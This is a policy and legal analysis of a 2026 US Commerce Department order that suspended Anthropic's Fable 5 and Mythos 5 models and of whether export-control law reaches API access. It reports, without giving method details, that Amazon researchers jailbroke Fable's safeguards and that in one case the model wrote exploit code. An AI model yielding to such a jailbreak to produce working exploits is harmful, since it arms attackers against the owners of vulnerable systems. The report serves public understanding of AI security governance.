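| Anthropic Specialized | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids | As for Red Team, plus malware protection on devices |
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals, companies, governments | Fewer refusals on GPT-5.6 Sol and some GPT-6 models | Exemption from retention not included |
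| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals on Astra; GPT-5.6-Cyber | Exemption from retention not included |
| OpenAI GPT-6 Cyber | Red organisations with separate approval | A version of Astra trained for security research | Approved networks; extra cyber monitoring |

Anthropic publishes more detailed entry requirements than OpenAI. OpenAI lists broader factors, including the applicant's ability to "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which leaves it more room for judgement. Anthropic also has considerable discretion. It considers whether a government could compel an applicant to hand over access, and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Both companies keep some blocks in place even for approved users.

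Anthropic reviews every new applicant for Specialized Access in collaboration with the US government, and says it is working with officials to make more organisations eligible, in the United States and abroad. It doesn't say whether officials can veto an applicant. If they can, the government can keep an organisation from using Anthropic's least restricted models without issuing an order.

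## What happened when the government cut off two Anthropic models in June 2026?

On the afternoon of Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an order restricting access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. By about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for every customer worldwide. The Commerce Department lifted the controls 18 days later. The department does not appear to have published the order, and officials have explained it only in general terms.

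### From release to shutdown

Anthropic had released the models on Tuesday 9 June, Fable to the public and Mythos to a small group of vetted partners. A source close to the company said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and the government had not objected. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that US officials, Britain's AISI and private testers had helped it try to break Fable's safeguards over thousands of hours, and that none of them had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic had said at the launch that it expected people to find narrower ones.

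Researchers at Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, found a way past the safeguards within days, and Amazon promptly told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials suggested he tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day. Jassy added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models. Axios reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

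Accounts of the Friday differ. An administration official told Axios that the government had spent hours early in the day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw its newest model. A source at Anthropic said officials called at 1 p.m., described a "national security threat" without giving details, and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Both accounts could be true if the morning's talks were about the jailbreak and officials raised the security threat and the deadline only at 1 p.m.

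The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., almost three hours after the deadline. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, quotes the letter's main demand that Anthropic get a licence from the Commerce Department before giving either model to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties and explained how to apply for a licence, but did not say why the restrictions were necessary.

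The letter restricted only foreigners' access to the models, but Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign, so it disabled both models for everyone and left its others running. This amounted to recalling a product that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

### The negotiations and the second letter

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday and met Commerce officials on Monday 15 June. By Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse, according to Herrera and Nolan. They cite press accounts in which officials insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many security experts say no current model can meet that standard. On Thursday, Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal that would include a method for judging how dangerous a jailbreak is.

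That day, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked what evidence Commerce had, whether models from other companies had the same ability, and whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem first. They also asked who would decide when access could resume, and requested a reply by 26 June.

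On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, this time to Anthropic's chief compute officer, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter's terms. Anthropic could now provide Mythos 5 without a licence to the organisations on an attached list, to their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place.

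The government restored access first to the model with fewer safeguards, even though the reported jailbreak was of Fable. This order is understandable because officials could check a short list of organisations, whereas Fable's safeguards would have to work against anyone who signed up. Lutnick wrote in his letter that Commerce had evaluated "diversion risks", the risks of a model reaching people other than its approved users. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic described the approved users as American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Anthropic's foreign partners had to wait for access.

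Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and the public could use Fable again from 1 July. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". A White House official later denied that the White House gives such approvals.

S&P Global (2026) describes the outcome as a partial reversal, while Anthropic says the controls were lifted. The difference may come from Mythos, which Anthropic had restored only to the approved American organisations as of 30 June. Anthropic was still coordinating with the government about access for its other partners, so a partner could still be waiting for Mythos even though the formal licence requirement had been lifted.

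### Competing explanations

The best-documented explanation for the order is Amazon's report, but Anthropic and the government disagree about how serious the finding was. On 12 June, Anthropic said that the technique had revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. On 30 June, it said that Fable had also, in one case, written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which the first statement had not mentioned. Writing such code is more worrying than finding a flaw.

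Anthropic then tested whether other models could do the same work. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, found the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic also names eight models that could reproduce Fable's exploit code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. If these results are right, Fable's answers gave an attacker nothing they couldn't already get elsewhere.

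The tests don't show what the technique could have unlocked on a harder target. Anthropic says it exposed no hacking skill unique to Mythos-class models, while officials maintained that it unlocked dangerous capabilities. Neither Amazon nor the government appears to have published the report, so outsiders can't settle the question. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read the report and told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with its contents. But she got the report from Anthropic and wasn't a reviewer both sides had chosen. Anthropic says that government testers also thought highly of Fable's original safeguards. If that's accurate, the jailbreak alone is a rather weak explanation for a worldwide order.

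The government may have had a second reason. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites a person familiar with the matter who said that officials suspected a China-linked group of having used Mythos. The source did not identify the group or explain how it got access. Anthropic replied that it prohibits use of its products from inside China, and that the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak and the controls.

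According to a Washington Post report summarised by Herrera and Nolan, Anthropic had sent the government a list of 111 organisations that would receive Mythos several weeks before the order, and the administration approved it. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One of these was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that it had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The company named in other press accounts denied any link with China.

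According to the same report, the NSA was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable's release. The Amazon report was therefore probably not the only cause.

The order's wording fits a concern about who had access. An American criminal can use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign one, so a rule about foreigners is a poor way to deal with jailbreaks. Mythos 5's users also had little need for a jailbreak, because Anthropic had already removed some of the model's protections. But Commerce may have written a rule about foreigners simply because export controls were the fastest power it had. The outcome fits the jailbreak explanation better, because the government released Fable after Anthropic had built a new classifier to block the technique. Probably both concerns mattered, and Amazon's report led the government to act that day on a request the NSA was already making.

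The administration also blamed Anthropic's attitude. David Sacks, an adviser to the president, alleged that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called the jailbreak minor and refused to fix it. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order "would have never happened" if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access. Sacks denied that Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon played any part.

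In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. CAISI could have had Amazon's report only briefly before the letter went out, though the government could also draw on testing done before Fable's launch. The evaluation Kessler described does not appear to be public.

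### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic did not concede that the jailbreak was dangerous, but it trained the new classifier. It admitted that the classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how much more often. When the classifier flags a request, the user gets a notice and the older Opus 4.8 handles the request instead.

The company also promised the government wider access before release to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. Officials will get both the model and its safeguards, so that they can try to break the safeguards before the public can. Anthropic will also notify officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, send them its reports on malicious users before publication, and take part in the Treasury's clearinghouse for software flaws. For outside researchers, it opened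 a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security problems.

It is unclear how many of these promises the government extracted. Anthropic calls them a mixture of existing work and new proposals, and some resemble what the June executive order had already invited developers to do. However, in his second letter, which announced the relief for Mythos, Lutnick mentioned Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". Commerce evidently thought the commitment was relevant, even if it was not a formal condition.

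Anthropic's proposed severity scale for jailbreaks could help in the next dispute. It scores a jailbreak on four things:

- how far it takes the user beyond existing tools;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how much work an attacker needs to turn it into a real attack;
- how easily other people could find or obtain it.

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon jailbreak would score low on the first measure, because weaker models gave the same answers. The government would presumably have disputed the second. If the two sides had agreed on a scale, they could at least have argued about specific tests.

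### Speed, notice, reasons and appeal

The government needed only about a day after Jassy's conversation with Bessent to issue a legally binding letter. Lawfare explains that this kind of notice, an "is-informed" letter, takes effect immediately, without the public comment period that a normal rule would require. Kessler said that it also doesn't need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review export licence applications. Cutting off the models was therefore procedurally easier than granting Anthropic a licence to provide them would have been.

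Anthropic had very little notice of the order, although it already knew about the jailbreak from Amazon. By the administration's account, the company had less than a day to respond to officials' concerns. Anthropic says it had 90 minutes after learning that the government saw a national security threat. Approved organisations then waited two weeks for the government to restore their access to Mythos, and the public waited nearly three weeks for Fable.

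The government did worst at explaining its reasons. Anthropic said on 12 June that it had received only verbal evidence, and it had to infer that a report it had seen was the basis for the order. Just Security noted at the time that the government had not published the order, its reason or its legal basis. Most of what the public knows about the letters comes from leaks. The second letter said that Anthropic had made "significant progress" but did not make clear how the company had resolved the original concerns. Commerce has not publicly identified the organisations on the approved list or the test that Fable had to pass, and it does not appear to have answered the House members' questions in public.

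Anthropic had no obvious way to appeal. It could apply for a licence, but that meant seeking permission under the order, not a review of whether the order was justified. The House members had to ask what criteria would apply to a licence and what would persuade Commerce to withdraw the requirement. Anthropic negotiated with Commerce, which had issued the order. An Anthropic customer sued, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its legal authority.

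The government's best defence is that it could not safely wait for certainty. Fable was available to the public, and Anthropic itself had described Mythos-class hacking skills as too dangerous for general release. The warning came from a major cloud provider that stood to lose money if Anthropic suffered. Officials could not know within hours whether the jailbreak was as narrow as Anthropic claimed. They could restore a model paused unnecessarily, but could not take back exploits that attackers had already obtained. The administration also says that it first asked Anthropic to act voluntarily and that Anthropic refused.

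Amodei had also endorsed this kind of power in principle. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) quotes a post from earlier that month in which he said the government should be able to block a model that poses unacceptable risks, including cybersecurity risks. But he wanted the decision to take account of a third-party assessment, and he wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Amazon's work arguably counts as a third-party assessment, though nobody outside the government can check how officials used it.

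This defence is persuasive for a pause of a few days, but much less so for the remaining two weeks, when officials had time to give Anthropic written reasons and a standard to meet, while keeping any sensitive technical details classified. It also doesn't explain why they shut off Mythos for vetted partners who were using it to secure their own systems, unless the concern about Chinese access was a large part of the decision. An emergency power could let the government suspend a model at once, with the suspension expiring after a few days unless officials justified it to an independent reviewer.

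Other developers had reason to take the episode as a warning. An administration official told Axios in June that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration, though the executive order does not require this. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could make the next developer come forward voluntarily. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the order's process. In October, Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reported that Anthropic had warned investors, in the prospectus for its stock market listing, that the government could take similar action again.

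## Does export-control law cover the use of a model over the internet?

Export-control law very probably lets the Commerce Department stop a company from sending a model's weights abroad. It is much less clear that the law covers a foreigner who uses a model on an American server, the main kind of access the June order cut off. Commerce had long treated the use of cloud software as outside its rules, and no court appears to have decided whether AI models are different.

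### The two grounds in the June letter

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* reports that Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Lutnick relied on one statute and one regulation.

The statute, section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the U.S. Code, lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. It is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main law on exporting things with both civilian and military uses. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Commerce had never before used this provision against a commercially available AI model.

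The regulation is section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes under the 2018 act. The section allows BIS to tell a company that "specific exports" need a licence because of an unacceptable risk that they will reach foreign military intelligence. The risk has to concern Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela, or a country under a broader American embargo.

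The order covered foreign persons from every country, including close allies, rather than following that list. Mayer Brown calls this use of the military-intelligence rule unprecedented. Commerce fairly often sends is-informed letters about chip sales to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that those letters usually deal with specific trading partners.

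The statutory ground has a procedural problem. The House members who questioned Lutnick asked in their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) whether Commerce had gone through the interagency and public-notice process in section 4817(b)(2) before identifying the models as an emerging technology. S&P Global reports that Kessler told Congress in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law didn't require one. If he is right, Commerce can control a technology first and leave the formal process for later.

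More basically, both grounds let Commerce require a licence for an export, but neither changes what counts as an export.

### What counts as an export

The argument depends on five terms. These definitions simplify the ones in the 2018 act and the regulations.

- An item is a physical good, a piece of software or a piece of technology.
- Technology is information that someone needs in order to develop, produce or use another item. Instructions for making a jet-engine part are technology.
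- An export is a shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States. Section 734.13, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export*, also counts deemed exports.
- A release happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or when someone passes technology or source code to a foreign person in speech or writing. This definition comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.15 Release*.
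- A deemed export is a release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The law treats it as an export to that person's home country. It doesn't cover object code, the form of a program that a computer runs and people can't easily read.

American citizens and permanent residents are not foreign persons under these rules. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports*, people with certain kinds of protected status aren't either. An Indian software engineer with a green card could therefore have kept using Fable in June if Anthropic had been able to tell her apart from a colleague on a work visa.

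Nearly every item in the United States, and nearly every American item abroad, is "subject to the EAR". But according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, this does not by itself mean that an exporter needs a licence. An exporter needs one only if another provision requires it, such as an entry on the Commerce Control List, a rule about dangerous end users, or an is-informed letter. Items subject to the regulations but not on the list are labelled EAR99.

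### An engineer in Toronto

Suppose a Canadian engineer at a Toronto bank sends some of the bank's payment code to a model on a server in Virginia. She asks the model to find a flaw and prove that it is exploitable. The model returns a paragraph describing a flaw, along with a short program that exploits it.

The government first has to show that the model is an item. This is plausible, but new. Mayer Brown notes that Commerce had never before treated a model, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The June letter also doesn't identify the other item that someone would need Fable or Mythos to develop, produce or use. (The regulations' definition of technology does include the word "models", but it has done so since at least 1996, long before anyone had AI models in mind.)

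Even if the model counts as an item, the government still has to show that somebody exported it, and this is the weakest step in its argument. The bank's code went to Virginia and the answer went to Toronto, but the model stayed where it was. Similarly, an American consultant who emails advice to Toronto may be exporting technology, but only the advice leaves the country.

The answer did cross the border, so the government could treat it as the export. The paragraph about the flaw may not qualify, because information that falls outside the definition of technology isn't subject to the regulations. The exploit is a better candidate because it is software, and software sent from the United States is generally subject to the regulations even if it isn't on the control list.

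Even then, an exploit might not need a licence. Lutnick's letter named the two models and did not mention exploits they might write. Section 744.22(b) would require a licence for an exploit only if BIS found an unacceptable risk that it would reach military intelligence in one of the listed countries. That risk seems low when a Canadian bank is testing its own payment code.

### A foreign user in San Francisco

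Suppose an Indian citizen on a work visa sends the same code to the same server from an office in San Francisco. Nothing leaves the country, so the government has to rely on the deemed-export rule.

Harvard Law Review argues that letting someone use a model doesn't release it, because the user gets answers to prompts but never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology doesn't reveal anything and so isn't a release. If the argument is right, Commerce had no authority to restrict ordinary foreign users inside the United States.

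The exploit is again more likely than the model to qualify as a deemed export. If the model writes the exploit in a language like Python, the user receives source code, which could make the answer a deemed export to India. If the model supplies a compiled program instead, the user receives object code, which the deemed-export rule doesn't cover. The rule fits an AI service poorly, because it could treat two copies of the same exploit differently based on their file format.

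### A copy of the weights

The government's case is much stronger if the developer copies the weights to a data centre in Toronto. The weights have then left the country, and it hardly matters whether they are software or technology, since both are items. Moving that copy later to Tokyo would be a "reexport", which the June letter also covered. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) calls weights the cleanest fit for export controls, but points out that a control on weights wouldn't reach ordinary API users.

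An export control on a model would apply to some of the developer's own staff. According to the Harvard Law Review, giving a foreign employee access to weights is probably a release of technology. A developer could reply that weights are more like object code, because a computer can run them but nobody can read them. Even if the government won that argument, the control might shut out researchers needed to fix the problem, as Rozenshtein warns.

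Commerce doesn't seem to have distinguished between receiving a copy of the model and using it as a service. In the second letter, which Axios quotes, Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for supplying Mythos to approved organisations, "including deemed exports and reexports". The approved organisations were American, so giving them the model inside the United States wouldn't normally be an export. The exemption mattered mainly for their foreign employees and any offices abroad, and most of these users would presumably have used the model over the internet.

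### Commerce's earlier position on cloud software

BIS issued advisory opinions on cloud services in 2009, 2011 and 2014. According to Mayer Brown, BIS consistently took the position that using software remotely is not an export if the provider doesn't transfer technology or source code. Companies widely relied on the opinions, and BIS still had them on its website in June 2026.

WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes BIS guidance that renting out computing power is not subject to the export regulations because the provider is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". This reasoning depends on what the provider sends, so it is hard to rebut by arguing that a hacking-capable model is more dangerous than accounting software. The reasoning is harder to apply when a model's answer contains an exploit, because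 the provider has then sent the user some software.

The opinions don't bind Commerce completely. Under section 734.3(d), nobody may treat an advisory opinion as a determination that an item is subject to the regulations. The opinions are good evidence of how BIS understood its own rules, but an agency can change its interpretation. Commerce had not publicly withdrawn the opinions before it sent the letter, so a company that checked BIS's website on 11 June would have concluded that API access was probably outside the rules.

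The Remote Access Security Act also makes it harder to argue that Commerce already had this power. The bill, which the House passed in January 2026, would amend the 2018 act to let BIS regulate remote access to items subject to its rules. WilmerHale reports that BIS itself had urged Congress to pass the bill and that it still hadn't become law by mid-November. If the Senate doesn't act before this Congress ends, the bill will have to be reintroduced in January.

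Courts usually give little weight to a bill that has not become law when they interpret an older law, because Congress sometimes passes a bill just to remove doubt. BIS's lobbying is more awkward for the government, because an agency confident that it could already control remote access would have had less reason to ask for the power. The outgoing Congress also described the bill as a way to limit access by foreign adversaries, so even if it became law, it might not support an order that covered Canadians.

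### The case for control

The most promising argument for control is that a model's answers are themselves technology. Rozenshtein suggests that an answer might count if it contained information needed to develop or use a controlled item, such as software for conducting cyberattacks. Another article in Just Security argues that frontier models can probably already generate information that export law controls. It adds that the rules fit these models badly because they assume a known sender passes a fixed document to a known recipient, while a model can write new text for each of a million unknown users.

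On this view, Commerce could control exploits without claiming that every conversation with Claude is an export of the model. But the June order also blocked harmless uses, such as a Toronto student asking Fable about a poem. To justify such a broad ban, Commerce would have to show that Fable's safeguards were too weak to block exploits while allowing harmless answers, so only a total cutoff would work. Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether the safeguards were that weak. Harvard Law Review adds that future answers don't exist yet, so a ban on all of them looks like a control on potential access, and BIS has said that potential access is not a release.

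The government could also point to distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers and, with enough of them, may obtain part of what the weights contain. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review counters with a comparison to object code, which the deemed-export rule leaves out even though a skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. If that possibility doesn't make object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why a single question to a model should be one.

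The argument is stronger against someone who is distilling the model. A user who sends millions of carefully chosen questions is trying to copy the model's abilities. Commerce could reasonably treat that user differently from the engineer in Toronto, but the June order did not distinguish between them.

Commerce can also defend the order's worldwide reach by pointing out that an order limited to China would be easy to evade. A Chinese intelligence officer could register a company in Toronto or connect through a server there. Mayer Brown accepts that, given the models' reported hacking skills, the public record offers some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. But the officer could evade the worldwide order too by using a stolen American account, because the order left Americans' access legal. It is also hard to describe every use by every foreigner as the "specific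 exports" that section 744.22(b) mentions.

The 2018 act may give Commerce a better way to block the customers it most wants to stop. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities* (2021) explains that the act covers Americans' activities in connection with foreign military intelligence services, as well as exports. Running a model for such a service might count as such an activity even if the provider exported nothing. Commerce could then order Anthropic to drop a customer linked to Chinese military intelligence without calling API access an export, though this power wouldn't justify cutting off the Toronto bank.

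Export-control law gives Commerce a good case for controlling weights and a reasonable one for cutting off users linked to foreign military intelligence. Its case for controlling particular exploits is arguable. Its case for requiring a licence for all foreign use is poor, and Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls the targeting of mere usage unprecedented.

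### Published models

Published software and information are generally not subject to the EAR. If an American developer posts a model's weights for anyone to download, the developer doesn't need an export licence when a person in Toronto takes a copy. Most open-weight models are therefore outside Commerce's reach.

Harvard Law Review suggests that the exclusion might have applied to Fable because the model was so widely available. This seems doubtful if the item is the weights, since Anthropic offered the public a service and did not release the weights. The argument is stronger if the government claims that using Fable amounts to receiving it. Anthropic could then reply that it had released Fable to the whole public, which looks a lot like publishing it. That reply wouldn't work for Mythos, which only vetted partners could use.

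Commerce can narrow the exclusion by regulation, as it has done for encryption. A printed book of encryption source code is outside the rules, but the same code in electronic form generally remains subject to them. BIS could try to write a similar exception for the weights of hacking-capable models. That exception would come too late for weights already released and would raise free-speech objections.

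### The weights control of January 2025

Commerce once had a standing rule on weights. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which mostly dealt with chip exports but also added the weights of the most advanced closed models to the control list as entry 4E091.

Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025) describes the entry, which applied to models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A developer needed a licence to send such a model's weights to any country, and BIS would presume refusal unless the destination was on a list of exempt countries. The rule also covered weights that foreign companies had trained on certain equipment subject to American export rules.

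The rule exempted published weights and the weights of closed models trained with less computing power than the most powerful published model, so each larger open-weight release could have exempted more closed models. BIS didn't think any existing model met the threshold when it issued the rule.

Training computation is a rough measure of hacking skill. A model trained with just under 10^26 operations might be excellent at writing exploits if its developer had trained it for that, while one trained with more computation might be mediocre. The entry also would not have applied to the engineer in Toronto, because it controlled model weights and not the use of a model.

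In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Most of the rule, including 4E091, remained in the regulations until a new regulation removed it on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The regulations therefore still contained a control on weights when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic in June, although his department had said it would not enforce it.

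Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) says that the November regulation also removed the provision on weights trained abroad. Commerce therefore no longer has a dedicated control on sending weights abroad, the kind of transfer that export law covers best. A developer sending a hacking-capable model's weights to Toronto would now need a licence only if an end-user rule, a letter or some other provision required one.

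### The November rule on rented chips

The regulation that removed the weights control also extended the reach of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) over remote computing. Chinese companies couldn't legally buy the most advanced American chips, but they could rent time on them in other countries' data centres. According to BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to prevent companies from using remote computing to get around existing restrictions. BIS also states that it issued the rule at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement inside the government.

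The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre abroad if the supplier knows that the data centre provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) puts one Nvidia H100 chip at 15,832 units, so 758 of them exceed the limit. A Toronto data centre that rented 800 H100s to a Beijing company would be over it, at about 12.7 million units.

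BIS attached the licence requirement to the chips, which are exported physical items. It treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a new transfer. The Toronto data centre may therefore need a licence to sign the Beijing company as a customer, even if it already owns its chips and none of them move. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that BIS can also impose the requirement by informing a company directly.

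The rule gives some support to the government's position on models because it shows that BIS is now willing to regulate the remote use of computers. WilmerHale calls it a significant exception to the earlier cloud guidance and questions whether BIS has statutory authority for all of it. BIS also claims that a 2023 rule already covered some of these rentals, which surprised lawyers who had read its silence as permission.

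But the rule doesn't adopt the June letter's theory. BIS regulated the use of a chip that had already left the United States. It did not declare that a user in Beijing imports a chip by running a program on it. According to the National Law Review, the rule's text doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, because their chips were never exported. A model in Virginia is in the same position, so the November rule would not have given Commerce power over the engineer's request.

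The rule might affect an American developer that runs its model abroad. WilmerHale reads it as covering some cases where a data centre's customer is permitted to use the chips but provides AI models to a company in an embargoed country. A developer that served many Chinese companies from a data centre in Toronto could therefore create a licensing problem for that data centre. This would be a kind of control on model access, but it would depend on the amount of computing power, not on the model's hacking capability.

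The rule took effect on 19 November, and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Legion LegalTech, an American litigation software company, sued over the June order on 23 June. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reports that the company filed in the federal court in Washington. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the complaint, in which Legion claims a contractual right to use Fable and calls the model "integral" to its platform. The order directly covered the company's employees in Canada.

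Legion asked the court to cancel the order, arguing that it went beyond the Export Control Reform Act. The Next Web (2026) reported that the company also planned to seek an injunction to stop enforcement. In its complaint, Legion also claims that Fable and its answers are "informational materials", which are protected under the law on emergency economic sanctions. The government can reply that Lutnick didn't use that law, and that the export-control act has no equivalent protection.

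A week after Legion filed, Commerce lifted the controls. The court does not appear to have ruled since on the order's legality or on an injunction. The government could argue that the case is moot because there is no longer an order to cancel. Legion could answer that the government lifted the controls voluntarily and could impose similar ones again, and that an 18-day order will usually end before a court can rule on it. Anthropic's warning to investors that the government might take similar action would support the first point.

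The government could also blame most of the harm on Anthropic's decision to shut off everyone, since the order did not forbid Anthropic to serve Legion's American staff. Legion's best reply is that Anthropic had no practical way to comply without shutting off everyone, and that Legion's Canadian employees would have lost access anyway.

Courts also have unusually little power to review export controls. People normally use the Administrative Procedure Act to challenge an agency for acting unreasonably or without public comment, but section 4821 of title 50 exempts Commerce's work under the 2018 act from most of that law. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese company challenged its place on a trade blacklist, and the federal appeals court in Washington confirmed that the exemption blocks ordinary claims under the Administrative Procedure Act. A company can still argue that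 Commerce exceeded the powers Congress gave it, but it must show a clear violation.

Legion's main claim takes roughly that form, so to win, it would probably have to show that treating API access as an export is obviously wrong, not just the worse reading of the law. The advisory opinions and the Remote Access Security Act help show that it is the worse reading. But a court might not call it obviously wrong, at least for a model that writes exploits, because a model's answers can arguably be technology. Commerce could therefore keep its order even with a rather weak legal theory.

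### A published control instead of a letter

Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use the 0Y521 category for models of concern. This is a temporary section of the Commerce Control List for items that BIS wants to control while it decides whether they need a permanent entry. The Y stands for the type of item, so software goes under 0D521 and technology under 0E521.

An entry in 0Y521 would describe the controlled models by their technical features and apply to every company. BIS might, for example, cover the weights of any unpublished model that scored above a certain level on a named hacking test. OpenAI and Google could then test their own models and apply for licences before making any transfer that needed one. The June letter bound only Anthropic and named only two models, so another company with an equally capable model had no new duty and no way to know whether it would receive a similar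 letter.

Publication would also let outsiders point out that the threshold was too low if weaker models already on the market passed the same test. The House members asked Lutnick whether Commerce had measured every model against the same standard, and a published entry would have partly answered them.

A letter is faster and reveals less, which helps if officials have just learned of a dangerous jailbreak. A public threshold could also help adversaries, which is the main argument for keeping the NSA's benchmark classified. As a compromise, the government could send a letter first, then publish an entry within a fixed period if it wanted to keep the control. Just Security notes that Commerce's letters about chips have often come before broader public rules.

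A 0Y521 entry for weights would have a much stronger legal basis than the June letter had, because sending weights abroad is an export on almost any reading. But the entry would not settle the Toronto case, because the control list determines which items need a licence and what counts as exporting them is defined elsewhere in the regulations. To cover the engineer's request, BIS would also have to change its definition of an export or a release, and it may need new authority from Congress to do so.

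## What other legal powers exist, and what limits them?

If export controls don't reach an engineer in Toronto who uses a model hosted in Virginia, the government has a few other powers it could try. Emergency sanctions law is the closest fit because it covers services as well as goods. The Defense Production Act and the government's power as a customer are better suited to making a developer serve the government than to stopping the developer from serving anyone else.

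### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president block or regulate transactions involving property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The president must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad.

Presidents use the act mainly for sanctions, some of which already cover cloud services. In 2024 the Treasury banned Americans from supplying people in Russia with cloud services for certain business and design software. The Treasury didn't have to argue that using software counts as exporting it, which is the weak step in Commerce's case for controlling API access. The Treasury can also sanction a named hacking group, and American developers would then have to close the group's accounts.

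An order against the Toronto bank would be harder to justify, because the president would have to declare an emergency broad enough to cover an ordinary Canadian company. The act wouldn't normally apply to an American in Ohio who uses an American developer's API, since no foreigner has an interest in that transaction.

Congress added an exception in 1988 and widened it in 1994. The president can't use the act to regulate, even indirectly, the import or export of "information or informational materials" in any format. The statute's examples include publications, films and news feeds. In 2020, federal judges relied partly on this exception when they blocked President Trump's restrictions on TikTok, which would have cut off videos that users shared. A model's explanation of a flaw in the bank's code looks like information too.

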